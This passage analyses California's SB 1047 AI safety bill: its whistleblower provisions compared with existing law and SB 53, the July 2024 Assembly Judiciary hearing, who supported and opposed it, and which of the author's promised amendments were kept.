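As printed, SB 1047 gave that engineer little protection. It protected employees who reported that a developer was breaking the bill's safety duties, but section 1102.5 would have covered those reports anyway once the bill became law. Judiciary staff made their most useful contribution to the bill by pointing this out and arguing for broader protection, citing the letter.

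Under the amended text, an employee could also report that an AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, "even if the employer is not out of compliance with any law". The model did not have to be a covered model, as long as the company had another model that was. For example, employees of such a company could have warned the state about a biology model trained with a tenth of the threshold computing. Employees of a company with no covered model could have relied only on existing law.

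The bill defined employees broadly to include corporate officers, contractors, and unpaid advisers who worked on a covered model's hazardous capabilities. A developer could not use an employment contract to stop them from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and could not retaliate against them for doing so. It also had to tell its staff about these rights and set up an anonymous internal complaint channel, with monthly updates to the person who had complained. At least once a quarter, the developer had to give records of the complaints to directors and officers who were not implicated in them.

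| | Labor Code section 1102.5 | SB 1047 as amended in July 2024 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Public and private employees | Employees, officers, contractors and some unpaid advisers of covered developers | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents |
| What they can report | Suspected violations of law | Violations of the safety duties, or an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Violations of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk |
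| To whom | Government agencies, people with authority over the employee, investigating bodies | Attorney General or Labor Commissioner | Attorney General, federal authorities, people with authority over the employee, colleagues who can investigate |

SB 1047 covered more kinds of concerns than existing law, but it banned retaliation only for disclosures to two state officials. This limit mattered most for models that were dangerous but legal. Suppose an engineer told her manager that a model worried her, and the manager fired her before she contacted either official. Section 1102.5 would have protected her if she had reported a suspected violation of law. If she had reported only a risk, neither law clearly protected her. This gap was important because most people probably raise a concern with their manager before they write to the Attorney General. SB 53 later closed it for the employees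 it covers.

The bill also did not mention former employees, although some who signed the letter had already left their companies. It let the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner publish a complaint if they thought this served the public interest, without requiring them to remove the employee's name. By contrast, the law for state employees requires the State Auditor to keep a whistleblower's identity confidential in most cases. Staff of the Frontier Model Division would have had that protection when they reported violations by the Division.

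Staff mistakenly wrote that the First Amendment protects both public and private employees who speak about an employer's misconduct. The amendment restrains the government, and it generally does not stop a private company from firing someone for what they say. The main cases staff cited on this point were about public employees. People at OpenAI or Google therefore depend on statutes for protection, so the wording of the bill's whistleblower provisions mattered more than staff implied.

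SB 1047 would have allowed much larger penalties for retaliation than existing law. According to Justia's *2024 California Code* (2024), an employer that violates section 1102.5 can owe up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. SB 1047 applied the same penalty to retaliation as to its other unlawful acts, so a first violation by the developer of a $100 million model could have cost $10 million, a thousand times as much. That money would have gone to the state. Remedies already in the Labor Code, such as reinstatement and lost wages, were probably more valuable to the employee.

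SB 53 kept the central idea that an employee can report a danger without having to show that it is illegal. But the final act covers fewer people than the 2025 draft, which also protected contractors. It protects only employees whose work involves the most serious safety risks, so a salesperson who sees an alarming test result has to rely on the general law. FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* confirms that section 1102.5 still applies to employees outside SB 53's definition, and that the remedies under the different laws are cumulative. It also shows that a court order in the employee's favour stays in force while the company appeals.

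### The hearing of July 2

SB 1047 was the tenth item on the Judiciary Committee's agenda that morning. Wiener had just presented a bill on pharmacy benefit managers, the companies that negotiate drug prices for health plans. While discussing it, he said that bill authors often begin with a private right of action and are "sort of forced" into enforcement by the Attorney General. For SB 1047, he described enforcement by the Attorney General as a deliberate choice in favour of innovation. CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Judiciary* (2024) records both discussions.

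He began by accepting the amendments and then spent some time on a claim that the bill would send AI developers to prison. He called this a scare tactic. Perjury means lying on purpose, and he compared a false certificate to a lie on a tax return. He was right that an honest mistake could not put anyone in prison. An officer who knowingly signed a false certificate could have gone there, since perjury in California carries two to four years. (Wiener removed the perjury provision in August.)

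He also described the grounds for a lawsuit more accurately than in June, saying that the Attorney General could sue if a developer skipped its evaluation or violated another provision. Later in the hearing he went back to saying that a lawsuit required a catastrophe.

Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, was the first witness in support. He had invented a mathematical function used inside ChatGPT and had built some of the most widely used tests of AI models, including one for knowledge that could help people make weapons of mass destruction. His testimony carried some weight because he was a leading designer of safety tests and told the committee that technical research would not be enough without laws. Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice testified next. He said people had threatened members of his group and attacked its credibility over the bill. He asked the committee not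 to let technology companies set the agenda for AI as they had for social media.

### Engines and open-source models

Laura Bennett, speaking for CalChamber, said the bill made developers guarantee that they could prevent certain harms. She compared this to making the designer of a powerful engine certify that nobody could use it to build an unreasonably dangerous car, and then holding the designer automatically liable for any accident.

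The comparison did not match the bill, which required reasonable assurance rather than a guarantee. Liability was not automatic, because the state had to prove a violation. The certificate had to describe the critical harms a model might cause and assess the risk that the safety protocol would fail to prevent them, so a company could have signed a truthful certificate that admitted some danger. The bill also excluded harm from a model combined with other software if the model had not materially contributed to the harm. This covered the equivalent of an engine that worked properly in a badly built car.

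Her complaint was stronger on foresight, because an engine designer knows roughly what people will do with an engine, while a general-purpose model has millions of uses. Wiener replied that the law puts safety obligations on manufacturers, as well as on drivers and pilots, to reduce risk. That is true of engines, and the approach works for AI as long as developers have to look for only a few well-defined harms. The bill's list of harms was short, but its last item, other harms of comparable severity, was not well defined.

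The second opposing witness was Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who had co-founded several companies, including the data firm Databricks. He also helped create Chatbot Arena, a popular site that ranks language models. He predicted that if the bill passed, Californians would stop building open-source models, so within a year everyone would be using ones from overseas, most likely from China. He also feared that researchers would leave for countries with fewer limits and more money.

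SB 1047 never became law, and by late 2026 the best models with published weights were Chinese. Chinese developers therefore did not need the bill to take the lead, though it might still have done damage if it had passed. Stoica's figures had already suggested this, since he told the committee that three of the top six open-source models were Chinese.

Six more people then stated their support and eleven their opposition, including a lobbyist for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

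### Kalra and Connolly on voluntary promises

Ash Kalra, the committee's chair and a Democrat from San Jose, asked Wiener about the claim that the bill put an untenable risk on developers. Kalra understood that many companies had already committed to similar or stronger standards. Wiener agreed and repeated that the risk of lawsuits already existed. He said that if someone used a model to burn down a building, the victims could sue both that person and the developer.

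Kalra also asked who would be liable once a developer had published a model for anyone to use. Wiener answered that people could already sue open-source developers too, though courts were still working out the law, and he pointed to the amendments on shutdowns and fine-tuning. His answer was accurate but left out the duty that most worried open-source developers, which was to consider before release what other people might do with the model.

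Damon Connolly, another Democrat, asked the opponents whether it was wise to rely on voluntary commitments when the harms were catastrophic. He also asked whether they had signed any and, if not, why. Stoica answered the first question, but nobody answered the second.

Stoica said the bill regulated hypothetical risks with hypothetical tests. He preferred that the state fund a research institute to study models and publish good benchmarks. He said developers would then compete to do well on them, because customers, rivals and the press would notice poor results. He added that governments had not regulated cars in 1900, and said the state could require the tests later if companies refused to run them.

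This was a more constructive alternative than most opponents offered, and better tests would have helped everyone. But competition works best on qualities that customers want and can see, such as whether a model writes good code. Customers have much less reason to care whether it could help a stranger make a virus, and most of the people a virus would hurt are not the developer's customers. A public ranking could embarrass a company but could not stop it from releasing a model.

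Stoica also objected that the bill tried to make models safe by limiting their cost and computing, even though safer cars and planes cost more to build. The bill set no such limit. Its cost threshold determined who had to test a model, and it counted only the computing used in training, so a company could have spent any amount on safety tests without becoming subject to the bill.

Wiener said that an enormous number of people had died by the time car regulation came in the 1960s. Traffic crashes were killing about 50,000 Americans a year when Congress passed the first major federal car safety law in 1966. The example supports his point about the harm done by waiting, but it also supports Stoica a little, because by then engineers knew from decades of crashes which features saved lives.

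Hendrycks answered Connolly more directly, saying that Meta had disbanded its responsible AI team, that Microsoft had done something similar, and that safety researchers had been leaving OpenAI. These events showed how quickly a company can reduce the staff it would need to keep a testing commitment, though they did not show that any company had broken one.

### Why add another lawsuit?

Patterson, who also sat on this committee, said people from all over the world had contacted him about the bill since June. He thought testing the models was a good idea and wanted California to remain a centre for AI, but he feared the penalties might be too heavy for something so new and might drive away investment. He asked whether the state could begin with testing and reporting.

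Wiener answered that the Attorney General did not have the capacity to "run around suing everyone". He said the office had filed almost no lawsuits over housing, and only in the most extreme cases.

This was meant to reassure developers, but it also made the law sound weak. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $5 million on testing a $100 million model. If there is a one-in-ten chance that the Attorney General will sue over a skipped test and win the full $10 million, the expected penalty is $1 million. A company that looked only at the penalty would skip the test. In practice it would also have to consider its reputation, private lawsuits and a possible court order against its model. Still, the penalties for a first violation look too light, and SB 53's are even lighter.

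Patterson then asked why the bill should add something for the Attorney General if people could already sue under existing law. Wiener said that the bill defined a specific responsibility to do the testing, and that this would reduce the risk of a disaster that led to other lawsuits.

He could have gone further and argued that the threat of a lawsuit gives developers too little reason to prevent the largest disasters. Tort law discourages carelessness by making people pay for the damage they do, which works only if they can pay. If a developer worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it loses $10 billion and its victims bear the rest. Its owners lose no more than they would in a disaster that just bankrupted the company. A duty to test applies whether or not the company could pay for a catastrophe. This argument is strongest for the harms on the bill's list, and it is a better defence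 of the bill than the claim that its liability was narrow.

Finally, Patterson asked whether the governor would support the bill, since he seemed to prefer a hands-off approach. "I speak for Scott Wiener, not Gavin Newsom," Wiener said. He added that the Legislature had not overridden a veto in almost 50 years, so the bill needed the governor's signature.

### The vote

Kalra, who had seconded the motion to pass the bill, said he found Wiener's six-page letter responding to critics thorough. He noted that he represented San Jose and Wiener represented San Francisco, and said neither of them wanted to stifle innovation in or between those cities. He thought the bill struck "the appropriate balance".

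The committee passed the bill 9–1, with no vote recorded for two members, and sent it to Assembly Appropriations. The no vote was the bill's first in any committee. Neither the transcript nor LegiScan shows who cast it, and no one announced or explained a no vote during the discussion. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's agenda lists twelve members, nine Democrats and three Republicans (Patterson, Diane Dixon and Kate Sanchez), so the count is consistent with every Democrat voting yes and one Republican voting no. Of the three Republicans, only Patterson had spoken about the bill, and he ended his questions without saying how he would vote.

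## Who took a side and who was heard

SB 1047 had more than four times as many listed supporters as opponents in April and about twice as many in June. By the summer, however, more people were coming to the hearings to speak against the bill than for it.

### The written lists

Committee staff end a bill analysis with a list of the organisations that have registered a position. Senate Judiciary Committee staff listed 41 supporters and nine opponents for the April 2 hearing. For the June 18 hearing, Assembly Privacy Committee staff listed 39 supporters, 19 opponents and four organisations with conditional positions. Staff did not sort the names by type. The sorting below is approximate because a few of the smaller organisations would fit in more than one row.

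| Position | April 2 | June 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Support: start-ups and other companies | 18 | 17 |
| Support: AI safety and AI policy groups | 17 | 14 |
| Support: investors | 3 | 3 |
| Support: unions | 1 | 1 |
| Support: others | 2 | 4 |
| Total in support | 41 | 39 |
| Support if amended | 0 | 2 |
| Oppose: business and trade associations | 9 | 17 |
| Oppose: individual companies | 0 | 2 |
| Total opposed | 9 | 19 |
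| Oppose unless amended | 0 | 2 |

The list of supporters changed little. It lost Imbue, the Future of Life Institute, the Foresight Institute, ForHumanity and a council of ironworkers' unions, and gained the service employees' union SEIU California, the Latino Community Foundation and Chapman University. Organisations missing from the list had not necessarily withdrawn their support, since the Future of Life Institute's representative stated its support at the June hearing. It is therefore unclear whether Imbue had changed its mind. Its absence matters more than most because Wiener had presented it in April as a start-up that backed the bill even though the bill would cover it.

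Senate staff wrote that "a host of tech companies and labor organizations" supported the bill. That was fair about the tech companies, but the staff's list of supporters included only one labor organization, the ironworkers.

All nine of the April opponents still opposed the bill in June, and ten more had joined them. Some of the newcomers, such as the Consumer Technology Association and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, had an obvious interest in the bill. Others, whose work was far from frontier AI, included associations of fuel retailers, title insurers and companies that supply road barriers, as well as two companies that handle workers' compensation claims. Groups like these often sign CalChamber's letters on business regulation, so their opposition shows how many allies CalChamber could gather rather than how many organisations had studied the bill.

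In April, Umberg said he had received only two letters against the bill, although staff had listed nine opponents. Staff described the opposition as Chamber of Progress and "a coalition of industry associations", so the coalition's eight members had probably signed one letter and Chamber of Progress had written the other. The 39 supporters had not each sent a separate letter either, since in June staff quoted a joint letter from "a coalition of labs, startups, and other entities".

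### Who came to speak

The next table counts everyone who stated a position at the four policy committee hearings, including the main witnesses. It leaves out Chris Painter of METR, who attended to answer technical questions and took no side.

| Hearing | In support | Conditional | Opposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| April 23 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| June 18 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| July 2 | 8 | 1 | 12 |

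People speaking for a sponsor or its sister organisation made 15 of the 23 appearances in favour of the bill. The other supporters were mostly advocacy groups and SEIU, joined on July 2 by Consumer Watchdog and TechEquity. SEIU's lobbyist, who said she was trying to be in two places at once, reached the June hearing only after the opponents had finished.

The opposition at the hearings was broader and included groups that staff had not listed. The Bay Area Council spoke against the bill in June and July. While testifying on a transit bill that same July morning, its representative told the Assembly Judiciary Committee that the council represented more than 320 of the region's largest employers. The Los Angeles Area Chamber of Commerce stated its support at the Appropriations hearing on May 6, but its lobbyist opposed the bill on July 2. Either the chamber changed its position or someone misstated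 it in May.

The one-sentence statements conveyed little about the conditional positions. On June 18 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined the opponents' queue but said it would support the bill if amended. Bauer-Kahan responded, "Threw me off there, EFF." The EFF representative did not say what the amendments were, and neither did the representative of BSA, a software industry group that opposed the bill unless amended. Oakland Privacy, the other conditional supporter on the list, did not speak.

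Only California Life Sciences hinted to the committee at the change it wanted. According to CalMatters' transcript, its lobbyist thanked Wiener's staff for discussing an exemption for the life sciences. The request was understandable, because the bill covered large models whatever their purpose and biological weapons were among the main dangers it addressed. On July 2 the group still opposed the bill unless it was amended, so the discussions had not yet satisfied it.

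### The developers who stayed away

No frontier developer testified in its own name at any of the four hearings, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft appear on neither written list. They were represented, if at all, by associations. Wiener named Google, Meta and Amazon as members of Chamber of Progress, and Microsoft belonged to BSA. TechNet, whose members included several of the largest technology companies, opposed the bill at all four hearings.

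Ion Stoica was the witness who came closest to being a developer. His company, Databricks, had released its own open model that March. Databricks put the cost of training it at about $10 million, a tenth of the bill's $100 million minimum. Andreessen Horowitz, an early investor in Databricks, stated its opposition in its own name the same morning.

An association's position can hide differences among its members. Around the time of the July 2 hearing, the Associated Press reported on a letter to lawmakers from Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, who argued that the bill would make AI less safe and endanger the open-source models that small businesses used. Three weeks later, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if Wiener amended it substantially. OpenAI did not announce its opposition until late August. Every policy committee had voted by then, so legislators could not compare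 the three companies' positions before those votes.

Companies use trade associations for many ordinary reasons, but staying away also spared these companies some awkward questions. In July, Damon Connolly asked CalChamber and a professor about voluntary commitments, though neither could have signed any. A Google or Meta executive could have told him whether the tests in the bill matched the ones the company had promised in Seoul and, if so, why it objected to a law requiring them.

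### Whether start-ups backed the bill

Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee that "an awful lot of startups" supported SB 1047. He was right according to the written record in April, which listed 41 supporters. Of these, 18 were companies, most of them start-ups, and no start-up had registered against the bill.

They were not a representative sample, though. Several already had a strong interest in AI safety. The software consultancy AE Studio researched how to make AI systems behave as intended, Elicit had grown out of a nonprofit with similar aims, and Gladstone AI had written a report on catastrophic AI risks for the US State Department. Others, such as Depict.ai, which makes software for online shops, and White Space Marketing Group, were very unlikely to train a model costing $100 million. The bill would have imposed no duties on these companies, so they had little to lose by supporting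 it. They may have been right about the risks, but their support was weak evidence that the duties were easy to meet.

The start-ups on the list were also nearly absent from the hearings. At the three hearings with detailed transcripts, only Ari Kagan spoke for one of them by name, and he also represented a sponsor. In June, the start-up incubator Y Combinator published a letter against the bill that more than a hundred founders had signed. After that, Wiener could still say that many start-ups supported him, but not that start-ups as a group did.

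He also said that "it tends to be the big companies" that called the bill unfair for favouring big companies. This was only partly true of the April hearing. Jess Miers made the argument for Chamber of Progress, but the group says its corporate partners have no vote or veto over its positions, and no large company had itself made the argument to the committee. CalChamber's coalition mostly argued that the requirements were unworkable and inconsistent with federal policy.

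Chamber of Progress did not change its argument much. In June, Assembly staff quoted the same passage about "special treatment" for incumbents that Senate staff had quoted in April. By then Wiener had added the $100 million minimum, which addressed part of the concern about newcomers. Encode Justice also reused much of its letter.

The opponents' better reply was that the bill could hurt small firms it didn't cover. CalChamber acknowledged in its June letter that recent amendments took "important steps" for the open-source community, but it was still concerned about start-ups. CalChamber's witness, Laura Bennett, said on July 2 that AI start-ups could lose the chance to build on the newest models, according to CalMatters. The scientist from the weather forecasting company had worried about the same thing in June.

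Wiener usually answered that almost all start-ups would have no new duties. That settled the question of direct costs, but not how start-ups would be affected if large companies stopped publishing their models. If Meta stopped, it would lose some influence over the market, while a small company that had adapted one of its models could lose the basis of its product. A very large company and a very small one can therefore want the same thing on open models, and pointing out that a large company is behind an argument does not refute it.

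Opponents lacked evidence that this would happen. No developer said at a hearing that it would stop publishing its models, and no witness estimated how many firms depended on such models. On July 2, only one person introduced himself as part of the open-source AI community, Chris Lengerich of Context Fund, and he had time for one sentence.

### What two minutes can carry

At an ordinary speaking pace, a witness can say about 300 words in two minutes. The four main witnesses at a hearing have roughly 1,200 words in total, equal to about three pages of the 38-page April analysis. That is enough to state a position and give one or two reasons, but not to take a committee through a definition, show how two clauses conflict and propose new wording.

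Witnesses also have to explain who they are. On July 2, Stoica used about 180 of his more than 400 words to describe his work and companies. He had made two points and was asking for "one more" when Ash Kalra, who had already let him run over, stopped him. In April, Umberg cut short both Miers and Nathan Calvin.

Members' questions were often more useful than the prepared statements because witnesses could answer without a time limit. Connolly's question drew out Stoica's idea of a research institute, and Umberg's drew out Miers's reading of derivative models. Painter attended on April 2, June 18 and July 2, but estimated what testing cost only in June, in answer to a question from Jacqui Irwin. That estimate is the only such figure from an independent tester in the public record of these hearings.

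On July 2, Wiener apologised to the public for asking people to testify while legislators walked in and out, which he called "very disconcerting". He told Joe Patterson that he kept repeating himself because he could not remember which legislators had been present for which parts.

The time limits on testimony were the same for both sides, but they favoured organisations with other ways of reaching the committee. A trade association with a full-time lobbyist can send a long letter, meet the staff and use its two minutes as a reminder, while an engineer who travels to Sacramento once may have only those two minutes. Longer speeches would not necessarily have helped committee members who were absent, however.

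Letters had the clearest effect on the bill, notably CalChamber's on the limited duty exemption and the Future of Life Institute's on audits. Staff and Wiener agreed on each committee's amendments before the hearing, so testimony could influence only the next version of the bill.

Wiener told the Privacy Committee that he had met large and small technology companies, venture capital firms, academics and advocates. He said he had met one group that same day that was never going to support him. The public record does not show what most of them asked for or which changes they won. One member, Patterson, said he had spoken to officials in other states and that people had contacted him by email, text message and Facebook Messenger. He could see from the messages how strongly people felt, but a member who receives hundreds of them cannot easily tell a widespread concern from an organised campaign.

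When Kalra explained his vote on July 2, he relied on Wiener's six-page reply to critics, probably the one Wiener had addressed a day earlier to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator. At about 400 words a page, the reply was twice as long as everything the four main witnesses could say in their allotted time.

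## What became of the commitments made on the record

After going through his concerns on April 2, Umberg told the Senate Judiciary Committee that Wiener had committed to resolving some of them, then corrected himself: "we will resolve all these things, actually". "And I have," Wiener replied, according to CalMatters' transcript. That was firmer than most of his answers on individual points, when he had usually said he was happy to work on the problem. A fair test of the commitment is whether the bill had solved each problem by July 3.

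In June, Assembly Privacy Committee staff ended their written commentary with six subjects on which Wiener had agreed to keep working with them, but they gave no wording or deadline for any of the six. At the other two policy hearings, Wiener mainly delivered on earlier promises. On April 23 he listed the changes he had made since Umberg's questions, and on July 2 he accepted amendments on enforcement and whistleblowers.

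The table compares earlier and later versions of the bill. For the April promises, the earlier version is the April 8 text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), which still contained everything Umberg had questioned. For the June promises, it is the text that came out of the June 18 hearing. The later wording is from LegiScan's copy of the July 3 text.

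| Promise | Hearing | Wording before | Wording on July 3 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase in the start date | April 2 | No delay for duties or remedies | Civil penalties only for violations from 2026; no delay for most duties | Partly kept |
| Consider letting the Division change the computing metric | April 2 | Fixed at 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Division resets the number of operations by 2027, then yearly | Partly kept |
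| Define or remove "reasonable cause" | April 2 | Attorney General "shall" sue on "reasonable cause to believe" | Attorney General "may" sue; no stated threshold | Kept |
| Limit joint and several liability | April 2 | "defendants shall be jointly and severally liable" for penalties | Only affiliated companies structured to avoid liability | Kept |
| Reconcile good-faith errors with unreasonable determinations | April 2 | Two conflicting clauses | Neither clause | Kept |
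| Respect the Judicial Council's role in jury instructions | April 2 | Division submits proposals | Council may adopt them "at its discretion" under its own procedures | Kept |
| Work on punitive damages | April 2 | "monetary damages to persons aggrieved" | Punitive damages under the Civil Code | Kept |
| Restructure enforcement | June 18 | Lawsuits by the Attorney General only | List of unlawful acts; Labor Commissioner may also sue | Kept |
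| Expand whistleblower protections | June 18 | Reports of violations | Also reports of dangers that break no law | Kept |
| Move CalCompute to the university system | June 18 | "The Department of Technology shall commission consultants" | Same | Dropped |
| Flesh out the board | June 18 | Five members | Same | Dropped |
| Refine the exemption for public information | June 18 | "otherwise publicly accessible" | Adds "from sources other than a covered model" | Partly kept |
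| Clarify terminology | June 18 | "hazardous capabilities" left in two places | Left in three places; some other wording clearer | Partly kept |

As of the July 3 text, Wiener had kept seven of the 13 promises, partly kept four and done nothing about the other two. He still had until the end of August to address them.

All seven promises he kept concern lawsuits or employees' legal rights. The other six concern the state's new institutions, the technology or the bill's general wording, and he fully kept none of them. One likely reason is that both judiciary committees had lawyers pressing for specific fixes, often with wording available in existing law. Moving a computing project to a university, by contrast, requires negotiating with the university.

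### From a question to a clause

Wiener added punitive damages to the bill after Umberg pointed out that it did not provide for them. By June 20, the clause allowed "monetary damages, including punitive damages, to persons aggrieved".

That answered Umberg but left open what a developer would have to do to deserve punishment. The July 3 text set that standard by reference to the Civil Code. One short exchange had led to two rounds of drafting. The result was harder on developers than the April text, so keeping a commitment did not always mean conceding to the bill's opponents.

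The provision on jury instructions went through similar stages. The April version covered lawsuits by people injured by a hazardous capability. By June, the instructions covered cases involving violations of the developer's duties, and the Judicial Council could choose whether to adopt them. The July text added that the Council would follow its own policies and procedures, but it also required the Division to incorporate a list of factors into its proposal that it previously only had to consider.

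By June 5, Wiener had resolved the conflict between the protection for good-faith errors and the rule against unreasonable determinations in the developer's favour. He had added a sentence saying that a determination resulting from a good-faith error did not count as unreasonable if the error was properly reported.

Two weeks later, the Assembly Privacy Committee removed the limited duty exemption and both clauses with it. This resolved the contradiction, so the table lists the promise as kept, but it also removed the explicit protection for honest mistakes. Developers needed that protection less than before because they no longer had to certify that a model lacked hazardous capabilities. They still had to assess the model and decide whether its risks were unreasonable, and a company that made an honest mistake in doing so would have had to argue that it had acted reasonably.

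### How one promise undid another

Wiener had agreed to phase in parts of the act, and by June 20 the bill partly reflected this by delaying several of the remedies a court could order. But the July rewrite of the enforcement section kept only one of those delays.

| Remedy | Violations covered, June 20 text | Violations covered, July 3 text |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty | From January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2026 |
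| Order to delete a model | From January 1, 2026 | From the start of the act |
| Order to shut a model down | From January 1, 2026, or earlier if it posed an imminent threat | From the start of the act |
| Monetary damages | From July 1, 2025 | From the start of the act |

If a developer had released a covered model in March 2025 without the required safeguards and the model had damaged someone's property, a court applying the June text could not have awarded damages for that violation or ordered the developer to delete the model. Under the July text, it could have done both, though it still could not have imposed a civil penalty. In keeping his June promise to restructure enforcement, Wiener had therefore withdrawn part of his concession to Umberg.

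Even the June delays did little to address Umberg's main concern, whether the state would be ready. Developers would have had to send their safety protocols to the Frontier Model Division from the beginning of 2025. The Board of Frontier Models was to supervise the Division directly, but the board would have had no members until January 1, 2026. The Governor could have appointed an executive officer sooner, so someone might have been in charge during that first year.

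The bill also set later dates, 2027 for new computing thresholds and 2028 for outside audits. But Assembly staff had added these tasks in June, so their dates did not postpone anything Umberg had complained about, and it is generous to call this promise "partly kept."

### The number changed but the metric stayed

The bill only partly adopted Umberg's idea of letting the Division change the metric. The June 5 text required the Division to publish guidance by July 2026 to help developers work out whether the bill covered a model, but this guidance could not change the threshold. The Assembly Privacy Committee replaced the guidance with annual regulations that could raise or lower the threshold, and this provision was still in the bill on July 3.

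The regulations had to set one amount of computing for new models and another for fine-tuning. The Division could have raised the threshold for new models from 10^26 operations to 10^27, but it could not have switched to a different measure, such as a model's score on tests of biological knowledge. If counting operations became outdated, as people had warned Umberg it would, the Legislature would still have had to amend the law.

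### CalCompute and the board

Despite the promise to move CalCompute, the section of the bill creating it was word for word the same on July 3 as on April 8. The Department of Technology would still hire consultants to plan it, and could still accept private donations without the stronger protection against industry influence that Senate Judiciary staff had suggested.

There are a few plausible reasons for this. The University of California has considerable independence under the state constitution, so the Legislature cannot simply assign it a new project as it can a state department. The section was also not urgent, since it would take effect only if a future budget paid for it. And the next committee to hear the bill was Judiciary, whose staff were busy with enforcement and whistleblowers.

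María Elena Durazo's request on April 2 had fared no better. She wanted the bill to deal more deliberately with unequal access to technology, and Wiener told her, "we'll keep working on that". By July 3, the bill had no provision on internet access and no new one on equity. Durazo had offered no specific amendment, while Umberg had pointed to particular phrases and explained what was legally wrong with them. A drafter could fix such phrases quickly, but would have had to work out a policy before acting on Durazo's request.

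The board promised in June also kept the same five seats, filled by the same appointers. The text did not supply details that "fleshing out" its structure should have included, such as how long members would serve, how they would vote or what expertise the two legislative appointees needed.

### The exemption and the leftover terms

Assembly Privacy staff had admitted two faults in the exemption for public information, and the July wording dealt only with the one about information produced by another advanced model. Even that fix left a gap, because the bill classed a copy of a covered model separately, as a "covered model derivative". Read literally, a copy of a dangerous model on somebody else's server could count as a source "other than a covered model" and so exempt the original. A court would probably reject that reading because it defeats the purpose of the change, but adding two words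 would have avoided the argument. Information from a smaller AI model would count as publicly accessible on any reading.

Some of the terminology improved. The bill had required companies that rent out computing power to be able to shut down a "customer's administered models", which the July text changed to the much clearer "models under the customer's control". But in rewriting the passage on jury instructions, the drafters brought back a term that staff had tried to remove in June. The passage required the Division to address a model's "potential hazardous capabilities", which the bill no longer defined. A clause on the Division's regulations also still required it to consider "both of the following" and then listed three things.

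### Changes without a recorded origin

LegiScan's history of the bill lists the date of each amendment and whether it came from the author or a committee, but not who asked for it. Some changes are still easy to trace. Four of the changes Wiener listed on April 23 addressed Umberg's questions, and the changes to enforcement and whistleblower protections came through the Assembly Judiciary Committee, as promised in June.

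The removal of "reasonable cause" is harder to date. Umberg questioned the phrase on April 2, Wiener left it out of his list on April 23, and it was gone from the enforcement section by June 20. The June 18 analysis does not narrow the date further, because its summary of enforcement repeats the California Senate Judiciary Committee's April analysis almost word for word, including a description of the joint liability clause that Wiener had said he deleted two months earlier. Umberg is the obvious source of the change, but the same revision also made suing optional for the Attorney General, which Umberg had not requested at the hearing. The phrase remained in the whistleblower section, where it was less of a problem because the Labor Code already uses it for employees' disclosures.

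It is even less clear who deserves credit for the $100 million minimum and the limit on how much fine-tuning a derivative model could receive. Both dealt with weaknesses related to Jess Miers's argument that the bill favoured established companies. But Wiener had told Umberg on April 2 that he would not promise amendments based on that argument, and many other people were lobbying him by June. Jacqui Irwin suggested on June 18 that the Division should have fewer functions, and the July text removed its duty to accredit auditors. That change may have been a response to her or may have followed from the new audit rules. The Division's list of duties had 12 numbered items in both April and July.

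Two July 3 changes to the definition of critical harm are more important. The first limited the cyberattack provision to a model "providing precise instructions" for an attack on critical infrastructure. If an attacker used a model to identify a power company's weakest system but worked out the rest himself, the developer could have argued that the provision did not apply. The state might then have had to rely on the vague final category of comparable harms.

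The second change widened the part on autonomous models. The June version covered a model's conduct only if it amounted to a serious or violent felony. The July version covered any crime that required intent, recklessness or gross negligence, if the model acted with limited human oversight and caused death, serious injury or loss of property. A model that hacked into banks and stole $500 million might not have met the June definition, because computer fraud is not on California's lists of serious and violent felonies, but it would have met the July one.

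Neither change fits the June commitment on terminology, which was supposed to leave the bill's overall impact unchanged. The Judiciary Committee's vote added both to the bill, but the printed text doesn't indicate who wanted them.

In August, the Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill with what Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) called "significant amendments". These removed the Frontier Model Division, so the promises about its powers no longer applied. The final bill made the Government Operations Agency responsible for updating the thresholds and enlarged the board to nine members.
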